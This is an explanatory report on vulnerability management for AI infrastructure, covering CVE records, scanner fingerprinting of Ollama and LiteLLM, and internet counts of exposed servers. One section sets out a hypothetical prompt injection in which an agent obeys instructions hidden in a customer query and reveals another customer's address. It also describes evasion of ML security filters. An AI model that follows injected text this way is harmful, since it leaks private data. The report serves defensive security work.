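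Many of its entries would be of little use to a scanner. One report from 2025 describes a model that judges whether text is positive or negative. Its results for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" were biased depending on the country. A team choosing a model might want to know this, but the report doesn't include a software update to install.

The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, covers harms ranging from a fatal crash involving a self-driving car to a wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error. Each entry gives the date, the system, the organisation that allegedly deployed it and the people harmed. Fields for the cause or the attacker's intent are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently. One incident can have many reports, so in March 2026 the database had 5,499 reports but only 1,366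 incidents.

MITRE's ATLAS describes how attackers target AI systems, from gathering information about a model to stealing credentials or tampering with training data. It can help a team decide what to watch for after a break-in. Krawczyk and colleagues rate ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature and reliable of the AI sources they reviewed, but Fenmoor could not use either to find out which version of LiteLLM to install.

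Huntr, a bounty programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, is closer to an ordinary vulnerability catalogue. Bieringer and colleagues class its entries as ordinary security flaws rather than AI-specific ones. They list no machine-readable download for it, so scanners will usually pick up huntr's discoveries through the CVE records published afterwards.

### How a vendor builds its own database

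A scanner company can avoid some of the NVD's gaps by keeping its own records. Tenable says it doesn't depend on the NVD for its checks or scores and presents this as a reason to buy its products. But such records need constant work. In *VDB Woes*, the security blogger Jericho (2026) describes two main difficulties: analysing each flaw takes time, and users keep asking for more data, faster and with fewer mistakes.

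The company must first choose which products count as AI software. GitHub's advisories have no field for this, so Shifat and colleagues searched those published between January 2025 and January 2026 for words such as "llm", "ollama" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories and sorted the 133 affected packages by hand after reading their documentation. They judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, performed LLM functions such as running models or managing prompts. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools that people often use with LLMs, and the other 33 were unrelated to LLMs. A keyword search can also miss an AI product whose advisory uses none of the chosen words.

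Next, the company collects advisories for those products from makers' own sites and public catalogues and turns each into a rule. A simplified record for Fenmoor's gateway could look like this:

```yaml
product: litellm
same_flaw_as: [CVE-2026-42208, GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc]
affected_versions: ">= 1.81.16 and <= 1.83.6"
weakness: CWE-89
severity: "9.8 (CVSS 3.1)"
sources: [OSV, NVD]
```

The version line needs particular care because an advisory may omit the first affected version or change after publication. If the company left out the lower limit here, the scanner would flag old versions that never had the flaw. If the company set the upper limit one release too low, the scanner would miss some vulnerable gateways.

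Some weaknesses never get a CVE. Spring and colleagues give the example of badly set file permissions, which are a mistake on one machine rather than in the product. A vendor can still write a check for an Ollama server that requires no login and give that check an internal number. EPSS and KEV both use CVE identifiers, so such an entry can't have an EPSS score or appear in KEV, and the vendor has to judge its urgency another way.

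The company also has to remove duplicates. GitHub's identifier and the CVE refer to the same LiteLLM flaw, so a database that stored them separately would report the flaw twice. A flaw first recorded under an internal number may get a CVE months later, and someone must then merge the two records. One advisory can also cover several flaws with different fixes, and merging those flaws into one record would hide fixes that still need to be applied.

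Tencent's open collection, part of its free scanner AI-Infra-Guard, began in 2025. In August 2026, the project reported that the collection held more than 2,000 CVEs. Shifat and colleagues linked 260 advisories definitely or possibly to LLMs, but that total isn't directly comparable because they searched one catalogue over about a year.

Vendors' totals are no easier to compare. A vendor that counts CVEs has one entry for the LiteLLM flaw, while a vendor that counts detections may have two, one for a scan with a login and one for a scan from outside. A vendor that includes general machine-learning libraries will also have a larger total than one that covers only LLM software. A buyer would learn more by giving each vendor the list of products in the buyer's own register and asking which flaws in them the scanner can detect.

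### Should a model's behaviour get a CVE?

Suppose a customer hides instructions in a shipment query, and Fenmoor's agent obeys them and reveals another customer's address. This is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. There may be no faulty line of code to fix. People disagree about whether such a weakness should get a CVE, and if so, whether the entry should name the model, the agent or both.

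Spring and colleagues, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning did get CVEs. CVEs matter in practice because the NVD requires one for every entry, and when US government rules direct agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, people generally take that to mean those in the NVD. Commercial scanners are also organised around CVEs. People who run the affected systems may therefore never hear of a weakness that has no CVE, even if researchers know it well.

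CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent for giving an identifier to a weakness in a method rather than in a single product. It covers MD5, a method of producing short codes that identify files, because an attacker can make two different files with the same code. Any product that depends on MD5 for security inherits the weakness. Models trained by a vulnerable method arguably inherit its weaknesses in the same way.

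The 2020 CVE rules had no strict definition of a vulnerability and left most decisions to the CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organisations that assign CVE entries. If a product's owner considered a reported problem a vulnerability, the CNA had to accept it. If the CNA decided that the problem broke the product's security policy, it was normally expected to accept it. For other reports of harm, the CNA could choose whether to accept them. These rules gave model makers considerable influence, since an owner could secure an entry for its own product by accepting that a problem was a vulnerability.

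Cattell and colleagues (2024) quote a definition of a vulnerability that covers weaknesses in software, firmware, hardware and services that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition could cover a hosted model. It could also cover the example of Fenmoor's customer, because an attacker obtains private data. A model that is merely biased or often wrong fits less well, since there may be no attacker.

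Cattell and colleagues doubt that the CVE process suits models, even for security problems. Users expect models to make mistakes, so a single bad answer doesn't establish a flaw. A spam filter's maker learns little from one unwanted email getting through, but an easy, repeatable way to get past the filter is worth reporting. Cases in between need statistical evidence, and a company could use its own figures to dismiss valid complaints when outsiders can't check them.

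Another obstacle is that customers reach many models through a provider's service, which may change without a visible version number. After a change, outsiders may be unable to reproduce the problem. CVEs for online services exist, but Cattell and colleagues describe them as rare. An entry for Fenmoor's hosted model might describe a past failure without showing whether it could still happen.

Past decisions about which flaws get a CVE have been hard to predict. CVE-2019-20634 covers a flaw in an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. The filter revealed its scores, which an attacker could use to train a copy and look for ways around the original. Researchers also found a way to get malware past a detector from Cylance, but that discovery received a note from CERT and no CVE, although both cases involved evading a security product's model.

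Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process for "flaws", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Model makers would publish that purpose in advance, an automated system would try to reproduce each report, and an independent panel would settle disputes. A maker could protect itself by defining the purpose very narrowly. The proposal partly addresses this by letting the scope expand to include common uses that the maker didn't foresee, but people trusted by both sides would still have to decide which uses were common enough.

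Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) prefer a separate database for AI vulnerabilities in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*. They argue that the NVD suits static flaws in code but handles changing models and training data badly. Their proposed record has 15 fields, including details of the model, the root cause and an identifier called an AI-CVE. They also want new severity scores, because a model's behaviour can change after scoring and an attack may make its decisions worse without causing an obvious failure.

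The example record from Fazelnia and colleagues shows how difficult such a record is to write. It describes membership inference, an attack that uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's data was in its training set, and suggests useful defences, such as returning less precise answers. But it names the affected products as Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, lists Facebook as the model's creator and gives the version as "2017", so a scanner couldn't match it to anything in a customer's register. It also rates the severity at 9.0 out of 10, although the researchers acknowledge that a reliable scoring system for AI still needs research.

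Others think that treating AI as a special case distracts from the larger problem. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) summarises a meeting on government software supply chains, where participants argued that AI is software and can have CVEs like any other software. They thought that someone who analyses an LLM system only as AI misses most of what can go wrong with it.

The advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied largely support this for flaws that already have entries. The most common mistakes were familiar ones, such as letting an attacker insert code or commands, or loading untrusted data unsafely. The researchers found no new type of coding mistake specific to LLMs, partly because they looked at GitHub's advisories, which describe flaws in packages and are unlikely to include a problem that has no faulty package.

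The same study also shows that the ordinary labels leave out some LLM risks. Two researchers reread 100 of the advisories and classified them using an OWASP list of LLM risks. They found that 18% involved prompt injection and 20% involved excessive agency, meaning that a model had more power to act than was safe. One advisory, for the spacy-llm package, records the mistake as code injection. That label is correct, but it doesn't show that an attack could pass through prompt templates and text that the model generates.

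Prompt injection can already lead to a CVE when a product lets a model's output do something dangerous, such as run a command. The maintainers can then add a check or remove a permission and release a fixed version. For these vulnerabilities, adding a field to existing records to describe the model's role would probably help more than creating a separate database. Teams could keep using the same identifiers, and scanners could keep matching package versions.

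The case for a separate record is stronger when the weakness is in the model itself. Bieringer and colleagues propose one record for a vulnerability and another for each incident it causes, with details of the exact model, its supplier and its intended use. In late 2025, the European standards body ETSI chose their scheme as the basis for a standard on exchanging such information. The researchers acknowledge that reviewing and labelling the reports, much as CNAs do for CVEs, could require a lot of staff. Judging by the NVD's backlog, funding those reviewers may be harder than agreeing on the fields.

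## How does a scanner match a running service to a known vulnerability?

Fenmoor's register now has an entry for an Ollama server, and the catalogues list flaws in Ollama. A scanner matches the server to those flaws by requesting pages from it, working out which product and version sent them, and comparing that version with the ones each flaw affects. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues described how Tencent's free scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, does this. Their description is detailed enough to work out by hand what the scanner would report about Fenmoor's server and when that report would be wrong.

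One example is CVE-2024-37032, a flaw in Ollama that Wiz's researchers found and reported privately to its maintainers, according to the company's *Probllama*. Ollama downloads models from an online store called a registry. Each file in a model has a digest, a 64-character code that identifies the file's contents, and Ollama uses it to work out where the file belongs on disk. Before version 0.1.34, Ollama didn't check the digest's format, so someone with a fake registry could replace the digest with a path to another folder and read or overwrite files there. Tencent's *Local deployment of DeepSeek carries risks* (2026) adds that an attacker could use this to run commands on the server.

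### Writing the rule

MITRE's *CVE-2024-37032*, the official record of the flaw, lists the affected version only as "n/a". The affected range, Ollama before 0.1.34, is in the description instead. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-37032* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same limit next to a CPE name, in a form that software can compare.

Someone has to turn that information into a rule. Tencent says this took a person about three hours for each flaw, and that its language model, Hunyuan, now does it in 30 seconds. The company doesn't say how often the model gets the affected versions wrong. For the Ollama flaw, the part of the rule that matters would be:

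```
version < "0.1.34"
```

In June 2026 the scanner had 1,443 vulnerability rules like this one and 107 fingerprint rules, covering 75 products. All but 87 of the vulnerability rules include the versions they apply to. Yang and colleagues note that these counts describe the collection's scope, not its effectiveness. The rules are spread unevenly across products. In April, 451 were for a single product, the AI agent OpenClaw, according to Tencent's release notes, *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.3* (2026).

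### Recognising the product

To scan Fenmoor's server, someone enters its network address, such as `http://192.168.1.100:11434`. The last number is the port, a numbered channel on the machine. Ollama normally uses 11434. According to Tencent's *A.I.G*, the project's user guide, a range of addresses also works. The scanner can look for open ports itself, but it tries only a set of ports that AI software commonly uses. If Fenmoor had moved Ollama to an unusual port, a search of the whole office network might miss it.

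According to the guide, AI-Infra-Guard has no login of its own and shouldn't run on a public network, so Fenmoor would need to protect the scanner as carefully as the Ollama server it wants to check.

The scanner fetches the server's home page once and tests it against every fingerprint rule that uses that page. It then requests any other addresses that particular rules need. The rule for Dify, the agent platform, is:

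```
body="<title>Dify</title>" || icon="97378986"
```

Here `body` is the text of the page, and `icon` is a number calculated from the small picture a browser shows beside the page's name. The sign `=` means "contains" and `||` means "or", so either match is enough. Rules can also test the reply's headers or a digest of the whole reply. `==` means an exact match, `!=` means "does not contain", `~=` matches a pattern (a regular expression), and `&&` means "and". Most rules use `=` because it is fast, and it ignores capitalization.

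The Dify rule uses two clues, the page title and the icon. If a firm renames its Dify page "Staff Assistant", the scanner can still recognise Dify by its icon. If the firm also replaces the icon, the scanner will not recognise Dify and will report none of its flaws.

A loosely written rule can match the wrong thing. Praetorian's *January 30th, 2026* (2026) introduces Julius, a tool that only identifies LLM services. Julius looks for the phrase "Ollama is running" and for a list of models at `/api/tags`. A rule that used the phrase alone would also match an online tutorial that quoted it, but requiring both clues would prevent this.

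A protective layer can also hide the product from a scanner. Tencent advises putting a separate web server that asks for a password in front of Ollama, because Ollama has no login of its own. A scanner without the password would then receive only the web server's reply, so it would have no basis for reporting an Ollama flaw, even if the copy behind the password were years out of date.

### Reading the version

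Once a fingerprint rule matches, the scanner sends a second request for the version and extracts the number with a regular expression. Anyone who can reach an Ollama server can read its version at `/api/version`. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* describes people looking for open AI servers who also send this request to learn the version.

Other products take more work. MLflow, which records machine-learning experiments, doesn't show its version on any one page. The scanner has to fetch the home page, find the address of a script in it, fetch the script, and look for the version near a certain piece of text. The rule language can't express these steps, so the developers wrote a small program for MLflow. Such methods can stop working when a product's maker rearranges its pages, and the scanner will then identify the product but not its version.

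The scanner converts versions to plain numbers before comparing them. The first two columns below come from Yang and colleagues, and the third follows from the conversion.

| Version reported | Version compared | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| v1.2.3 | 1.2.3 | Nothing |
| 1.0.0rc1 | 1.0.0 | A trial release looks like the final one |
| 2.3.dev | 2.3.0 | An unfinished copy looks like the finished release |
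| b7824 | 7824 | The number is higher than any ordinary version, so the rule must also use build numbers |
| latest | Higher than every real version | An old copy looks new |
| Nothing | 0 | A new copy looks old |

The letters "rc" mean release candidate, a trial version published shortly before the final one. The Go Vulnerability Database's *GO-2024-2901* (2024) lists Fenmoor's example flaw as present in 0.1.34-rc1 and fixed in 0.1.34. If the scanner shortens 0.1.34-rc1 to 0.1.34, it will treat the trial version as fixed and report nothing.

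For a newer Ollama flaw, converting the trial release 0.31.2-rc1 to 0.31.2 does give the right answer. OSV's *CVE-2026-86289* (2026) lists versions up to 0.31.1 as affected and 0.31.2-rc1 as fixed. A scanner that kept the suffix and ranked trial releases just below final ones would match both flaws correctly.

Different parts of a reply sometimes give different clues to the version. If one page shows that a product is at least version 1.2 and another shows that it is older than 1.5, the scanner combines the clues into one range. If the clues contradict each other, the attempt to identify the version fails.

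### Four versions of Fenmoor's server

Suppose Fenmoor's Ollama server could be in any of four states when the scanner checks it for CVE-2024-37032.

| Server's reply | Is it older than 0.1.34? | Does the scanner report the flaw? | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.31.1 | No | No | Yes |
| No version | Unknown | Yes | Only if the server is old |
| latest | The scanner assumes not | No | Only if the server is new |

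For version 0.31.1, the scanner correctly reports no match for this flaw, but that version has a newer flaw, CVE-2026-86289. OSV published its entry for the newer flaw in September 2026, so a scanner with rules from June would report neither flaw. A clean result therefore depends on the date of the rules as well as the version of the server.

When the version is missing, the scanner matches on the product's name alone, so it would report every Ollama flaw in the collection for Fenmoor. If it treated a missing version as 0 instead, it would still report the Ollama flaw that affects versions below 0.1.34. But it would not report the flaw in Fenmoor's LiteLLM gateway, because that flaw's affected range starts at version 1.81.16. A match on the name alone does report it.

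Tencent added a way to read the OpenClaw agent's version in April 2026, when the collection already had 451 OpenClaw rules. Before then, by the scanner's logic, a fully updated copy of OpenClaw could have produced more than 400 false alarms. The release notes don't show whether this happened to any user.

The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Greenbone, the German company that makes the OpenVAS scanner, lists a missing version as one reason a scan may fail to report a flaw, and recommends logging in to the machine instead. For the same Ollama server, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard would report every known flaw, while a scanner that followed Greenbone's approach would report none. Neither result shows whether Fenmoor has installed the fix. Fenmoor has only one server and can check a false alarm in a few minutes, so Tencent's approach would suit it better than it would suit a firm with thousands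 of servers.

A scanner can also miss a vulnerable service if it reads the version as "latest". Developers put this label on the newest container image of a product, and a downloaded copy keeps the label as it ages. An Ollama image downloaded as "latest" in April 2024 would still have the flaw, but AI-Infra-Guard treats "latest" as higher than every real version, so no "older than" rule can match that label. Ollama itself normally reports a number, so the problem is more likely with other products or with tools that read the version from a container's label.

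The scanner reports every possible finding when the version is missing but almost none when it is listed as "latest", even though neither identifies the version that is running. Treating "latest" as unknown would be more consistent.

### Three levels of evidence

Yang and colleagues sort the scanner's findings into three tiers. One tier, verified findings, comes from rules that look for the problem itself. For example, one rule requests `/.cursor/mcp.json`, where the code editor Cursor keeps its list of MCP servers and sometimes their keys, and matches only if the server returns well-formed JSON. Another requests `.env`, a common place to store passwords, and matches only if the reply assigns a random-looking value to a credential. Such a reply is good reason to change the credential at once.

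The first of these rules could still report an exposed file when there isn't one. Many servers answer a request for a missing page with an error message in JSON, and the rule could match that message unless it also checks for an error code or for the expected contents.

A version-based finding, such as the one for Ollama 0.1.33, means the scanner read the server's version and found it in a rule's affected range. The scanner hasn't tried the attack, so the finding depends on the server reporting its version correctly and on the rule having the right range.

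Inferred findings come from the 87 rules that don't specify a version, so they are based only on the product's name. Some of these rules describe flaws in every version of a product, and at least one describes a flaw that Tencent knows about but hasn't made public. If a server's version is missing, any finding about it is also based only on the product's name, even if the rule specifies a version. Fenmoor should give both kinds of finding the same low weight.

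According to the user guide, a scan report shows the product's version, the matching flaws, their severity and links to fixes. The guide doesn't mention the tier. If the report omits the tier, a blank version field is the best sign that the findings are weak.

The scanner also calculates an overall security score by subtracting points from a clean result for each finding, according to its severity. Unless it subtracts less for inferred findings, a server that hides its version would score worse than an identical server that shows it. An old server labelled "latest" would score better than both. Fenmoor should therefore check whether a change in its score came from installing a fix or from a change in what the scanner could read.

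Yang and colleagues describe this part of the scanner as having "near-zero false positives on encoded signatures", but they report no test of that claim. Even if its signatures identified every Ollama server correctly, the scanner could still wrongly report CVE-2024-37032 on every updated server that hides its version.

They did test a different part of the tool, which looks for malicious add-ons for AI agents, on a benchmark of 5,520 cases. With the language model that ranked first, the tool caught 99.7% of the malicious ones and raised a false alarm on 6.6% of the others. A similar test of the infrastructure scanner would be straightforward, if slow: install old, fixed and trial versions of the 75 products, hide the version on some of them, and count the errors.

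### Names that don't match

AI-Infra-Guard matches fingerprint rules to vulnerability rules by product name, and the match is case-sensitive. If one rule file had "Ollama" and the other "ollama", the scanner would correctly report the server and its version but list none of its known vulnerabilities.

The July release notes for Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.5.0* (2026) list corrections to such mistakes, where names differed from those in the fingerprints. The developers also removed four CVE rules that had no matching fingerprint and repaired four files that the scanner couldn't read. The notes don't include the number of scans that missed flaws as a result.

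Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0* (2026) followed in August and fixed a crash that badly written version ranges could cause. It also added stricter checks on new rules, which now need an identifier and a severity. These checks catch a blank field, but not a wrong version limit in a well-formed rule. To find that mistake, someone would have to compare the rule with the original advisory or test it on a real copy of the software.

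Some scanners match services by CPE name, which includes both a maker and a product (`ollama:ollama` for Ollama). A scanner that records the maker differently needs a list of equivalent names to find the match. New products and products that have changed hands are the most likely to be missing from such a list.

### Fixes that keep the old version number

Companies that distribute Linux often backport security fixes, which means copying them into an older version of a program instead of moving customers to the newest one. This avoids other changes that might break something, but the program may still report its old version number.

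A Greenbone user reports a false positive in *GVM is giving false positive results on backported software installed on Ubuntu*. The scanner flagged OpenSSH 7.2p2, a program for logging in to a machine remotely, as vulnerable because OpenSSH's developers had fixed the flaw in a later version. Ubuntu had already added the fix to its own copy of 7.2p2. The user had to find Ubuntu's security notice to learn that the finding was false.

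Fenmoor is more likely to see this with the operating system Ollama runs on than with Ollama itself, which it downloaded ready-made. A large firm that buys its AI software from a Linux distributor could also see it with the model server.

To account for backporting, Greenbone rates the reliability of each check from 0 to 100%. Greenbone's *Reports and Vulnerability Management* assigns 30% to version numbers from programs that don't show which patches they have, usually open-source software with backported fixes. According to HostedScan, a company that offers OpenVAS as an online service, a rating of 100% means the check exploited the flaw. Results below 70% stay hidden unless the user asks for them.

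Greenbone's default setting hides many of the version-based findings that AI-Infra-Guard would report. That reduces false alarms, but a firm that never changes the setting could overlook a real flaw in software with no backported fix. A forum discussion, *Question about multiple plugins detect one vulnerability*, explains that Greenbone often has two checks for one flaw, with a low rating for the Linux check and a higher one for the Windows check, because fixes aren't backported on Windows. If the scanner can't identify the operating system, it uses the low rating.

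### Flaws that depend on how the software is used

Even a correctly identified version doesn't show whether an attacker can use the flaw, as with the error-log setting in Fenmoor's gateway. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-12055* describes a flaw that lets a user crash an Ollama server by uploading a malicious model file. Red Hat's coding assistant, Ansible Lightspeed, includes Ollama's code for development and testing but doesn't run the server, so customers have no Ollama server there to crash. A tool that only lists the container's contents could still report the flaw.

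Settings can also make a flaw worse than its score suggests. Tencent notes that Ollama normally accepts connections only from its own machine, but that its Docker container accepts outside connections and runs with full administrator rights by default. An attacker who exploited CVE-2024-37032 would gain far more from the container than from a copy that only its owner could reach, but the rule `version < "0.1.34"` gives the same result for both.

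The published severity scores for this flaw also differ, partly because they are based on different assumptions about logins. OSV's *CVE-2024-37032* (2024) gives it 8.8, assuming the attacker already has a basic account. Tenable's *Ollama < 0.1.34 Multiples Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives it 9.8, assuming the attacker needs no account. The higher score fits Fenmoor better, since its Ollama server doesn't require a login.

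### Logging in or testing the flaw

Tenable's check for the Ollama flaw works much like Tencent's. It reads the version from the server's reply, and Tenable states that the scanner "has not tested for these issues", so a paid scanner doesn't necessarily provide stronger evidence.

A logged-in scan can read the version from the installed files, even if the server hides it. On Linux it can also read the distributor's package version number, which changes when the distributor backports a fix. That would remove false alarms like the OpenSSH one, if the scanner knows which package versions include the fix.

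Checking installed files can also give the wrong result. If Fenmoor updates Ollama but forgets to restart it, the old program keeps running in memory. A logged-in check that looks only at files will find the new version and report that the flaw is gone, but a request to the running server would return the old version number.

A scanner can also test for the flaw without doing damage. For CVE-2024-37032, a tester could have the server fetch a harmless model record with an invalid digest from a registry the tester controls. An updated server should reject the digest. This test doesn't depend on the version the server reports, so it would also detect a backported fix.

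| Situation | Remote version check | Logged-in check of files | Safe test of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server hides its version | Reports everything or nothing, depending on the scanner | Finds the version | Works |
| An old copy has the label "latest" | Can miss the flaw | Finds the version if it reads the program and not the label | Works |
| A distributor backported the fix | False alarm | Right if it knows the distributor's package numbers | Works |
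| Nobody restarted the server after an update | Finds the flaw | Misses the flaw | Works |
| The software is installed but not running | No finding | Reports a flaw that nobody can currently attack | No finding |

Safe tests are harder to write than version rules because each flaw needs its own harmless version of the attack. They can also fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw. If Fenmoor's firewall stops the Ollama server from reaching the test registry, the server won't receive the invalid digest, and a careless test could record the flaw as fixed. Firewalls can also cause false alarms, and Greenbone rates some remote checks at only 50% because the reply may have come from a firewall rather than the program. A tester therefore needs a clear sign that the request reached Ollama, and should try the test on a spare machine before using it on one that staff depend on.

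A missing login is much easier to test for. If the scanner requests the list of models from Fenmoor's server and receives it without giving a password, anyone on the office network can do the same. Yang and colleagues say that often the scanner's only indication of this kind of exposure is that it recognised the product. For Ollama, recognition is a fair sign that the login is missing, but a product such as Dify can be recognised from its login page. Fenmoor could upgrade Ollama, get a report that lists no known flaws, and still have a server that every visitor on the office network can use.

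## What do internet scans show, and how far can their counts be trusted?

Fenmoor's Ollama server is open to everyone on the office network. Whether people outside that network can reach it depends on the office router. Fenmoor may be able to look up the answer, because several companies, including Censys, Shodan and the Chinese company FOFA, scan the whole internet and let people search the results.

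Researchers use the same data to count the AI software that is open to the internet. Fenmoor can easily check a result about its own address, but the worldwide totals are harder to interpret. Published counts of Ollama servers alone range from about 10,000 to 230,000.

### How the search engines collect their data

A scanning company's computers try to connect to one port at one address. If something answers, they send a short request, such as one for a home page, and save the reply. The company then applies fingerprint rules to the saved replies and adds the results to an index. Someone who types `product:"ollama"` into Shodan searches that index and sends nothing to the scanned servers.

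IPv4, the older and more common internet addressing system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses with 65,535 ports each, or about 280 trillion combinations. Scanning companies can't practically try them all every day, so they try common ports frequently and the rest less often. Records in the same index therefore differ in age.

In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) report that their company's scans cover all ports, recognise more than 200 protocols and run from several places on the internet. Using several places helps because a network may block one scanner or answer only visitors from its own region. Censys also removes old records. An index that kept them longer would list more servers, including some that had already gone offline.

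### Looking up Fenmoor's own addresses

Fenmoor first needs a list of its public IP addresses. Its internet provider can supply the office's address, and its cloud account shows the rented machine's. Fenmoor should then search for each address without naming a product. In Shodan, for example, `net:203.0.113.10` returns everything Shodan has recorded at that address, including software its fingerprints didn't recognise.

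The LiteLLM gateway should appear at the rented machine's address, because staff use it from home. Ollama shouldn't appear at the office's address, so if port 11434 is listed there, the router is probably letting outside connections through to the server. A firm with hundreds of addresses can pay for a service that repeats these searches. Censys sells one called Attack Surface Management and adds checks as its researchers find new kinds of exposure.

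A server can be exposed even if the search returns nothing. The search engine may not have tried that port recently, or the router may block the scanning company's computers but not other visitors. Some web servers show a page only to visitors who request it by domain name, so a scan by IP address would miss it. A search can also return an outdated result left over from an earlier user of the address.

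Fenmoor can check directly by browsing to port 11434 at the office's public address on a phone that isn't on the office Wi-Fi. If the phone shows "Ollama is running", the server is exposed. If Fenmoor doesn't run this check and a search returns nothing, it should treat CISA's exposure question as unanswered.

### How many of 320,102 matches answered

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used FOFA to look for 15 products for running LLMs or building software around them. The team wrote a query for each product based on details such as its page title, headers and usual port. On 20 April 2025, the queries returned 320,102 services, of which 155,423 were Ollama.

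The researchers then sampled the matches for 13 of the products and sent requests without logging in, using the request addresses in each product's documentation. They left out FastAPI and AnythingLLM because their request addresses vary too much between installations.

| Product | What the query looked for | Matches | Answered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | "Ollama" in the header, port 11434 | 155,423 | 309 of 384 | 76.2% to 84.1% |
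| Open WebUI | "Open WebUI" in the title, port 8080 | 37,242 | 2 of 381 | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Jan | "Jan" in the title, port 3000 | 28,445 | 5 of 380 | 0.6% to 3.0% |
| Jupyter Notebook | "Jupyter Notebook" in the page | 24,531 | 53 of 379 | 10.9% to 17.8% |
| vLLM | "vLLM" in the title, port 8000 | 6,077 | 10 of 362 | 1.5% to 5.0% |

The last column doesn't come from Hou and colleagues. It uses Wilson's formula for the uncertainty in a sampled share:

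```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

For Ollama, p is 309/384, n is 384 and z is 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval. Applying the interval to all 155,423 matches gives about 118,000 to 131,000 servers that would have answered. A simpler, more familiar formula gives almost the same result for Ollama, but its lower limit for Open WebUI is below zero. Both formulas assume that the team chose its sample at random, and neither accounts for errors in FOFA's list.

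Scaling up all 13 samples in this way gives about 133,000 services that would have answered, about 125,000 of them Ollama. The other 12 products had about 156,000 matches, but only about 8,000 would have answered. The total of 320,102 is therefore a poor estimate of how many systems strangers could use.

A match usually means only that a page or header contained the expected words. Open WebUI is a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, and it normally requires visitors to log in. FOFA can recognise it from the title of the login page, so a well-protected copy still counts as a match. Ollama has no login page, which helps explain why its response rate is so much higher.

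However, a low response rate doesn't prove that a product is well protected. Some owners may have moved the addresses that the team requested, and some matches may not be the product. For example, a search for "Jan" in page titles could also match a page called "January offers". Hou and colleagues refined their queries using known installations and checked some results by hand, but they don't report what share were wrong.

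Of the 384 sampled servers, 289 answered an Ollama request for their list of models, 220 answered a request to generate text, and 109 responded to the address for deleting a model. The researchers say they sent only harmless, read-only requests, so the last figure doesn't show that an outsider could have deleted anything on those servers.

Only nine of the 384 servers answered at `/api/version`. Hou and colleagues think this probably reflects owners tightening their security, but an owner doing that would be more likely to block text generation, which uses the processor, than the version number. Nine servers also answered at `/api/running`, which *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) doesn't list among Ollama's request addresses. A fault in the test, or servers that answer any request, could explain part of these results.

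Whatever the cause, a scanner relying on those replies could have checked only about 2% of the sample against the affected versions listed in a vulnerability catalogue.

One website name, nellasushi.es, accounted for 6,206 of the matches, all served from two internet addresses. Two other names had thousands of matches each. Hou and colleagues suggest that someone used automated hosting or copied the same installation many times. Counting addresses instead of services would have reduced the 6,206 to two, and someone trying to get those systems fixed might need to contact only one owner.

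### Censys's count for 2026

Censys (2026) announced on 14 October that exposed AI infrastructure had grown by 63% in nine months. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* that the number of addresses rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. The count covers 44 products, from model servers to software that connects models to databases and office applications. Censys sells tools for finding exposed systems, so it benefits from public concern about them, but it states that exposure alone doesn't prove a system is vulnerable.

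A large part of the growth comes from one new product, the AI agent OpenClaw, which first included a web control panel on 5 January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 on 7 April. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) gives a later figure of more than 54,000. If each of those panels had its own address with no other AI product on it, growth without OpenClaw would be about 30%, less than half the published rate. The drop from April also shows how much a total can depend on the month of the count.

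In July, Censys (2026) published higher totals in a preview of the report, counting more than 294,000 addresses for 43 products, up from about 183,000. The final report added a product but had about 10% fewer addresses at both dates. Censys may have removed false matches, as it did for industrial control systems in August after deciding that some of them were probably not real. The growth rate barely changed, at about 61% in the preview and 63% in the final report, because both totals fell by a similar proportion.

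According to the preview, exposed copies of two products that Fenmoor runs increased over the nine months, Langflow by 169% and LiteLLM by 97%. These rates don't show how many copies there were, and a product with few exposed copies can grow quickly by adding only a few hundred servers.

### Three in four n8n servers

The most common product in Censys's count is n8n, which people use to build workflows that connect applications, databases and AI models. Censys found 113,926 exposed servers running it, about 43% of the total. An intruder on one of these servers could gain access to many other systems, because n8n stores the passwords and keys for everything it connects.

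Censys could read the version on 89% of the exposed n8n servers it checked (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). Of the servers with a readable version, 76%, or 76,991, were running a release with at least one flaw that was published between December 2025 and May 2026 and scored 9.0 or higher under CVSS. The median server was 103 releases behind the newest release, a gap of about four months.

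The 76% excludes servers whose version Censys couldn't read. With those included, the share of exposed n8n servers running a release with a critical flaw would be between about 68%, if all of them had the fixes, and about 79%, if none did.

Censys checked which versions the servers ran but didn't try the attacks. Some of the flaws affect only servers with particular settings, but the share was still 75.9% when those flaws were left out. About a third of the servers had some protective software in front of n8n, which might block some attacks even on an old release, but Censys's figures can't show how often.

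Fenmoor doesn't use n8n, but a buyer or insurer could apply the same method to its LiteLLM gateway. They could detect the gateway from outside and, if it shows its version, check whether 1.83.4 falls in the affected range. They couldn't see whether Fenmoor has switched off its error logs, so their finding would be weaker than one Fenmoor could make itself.

### Five counts of Ollama

Counts of a single product should be easier to compare, but those for Ollama differ widely.

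| Who counted | Source of data | Period | What they counted | Result |
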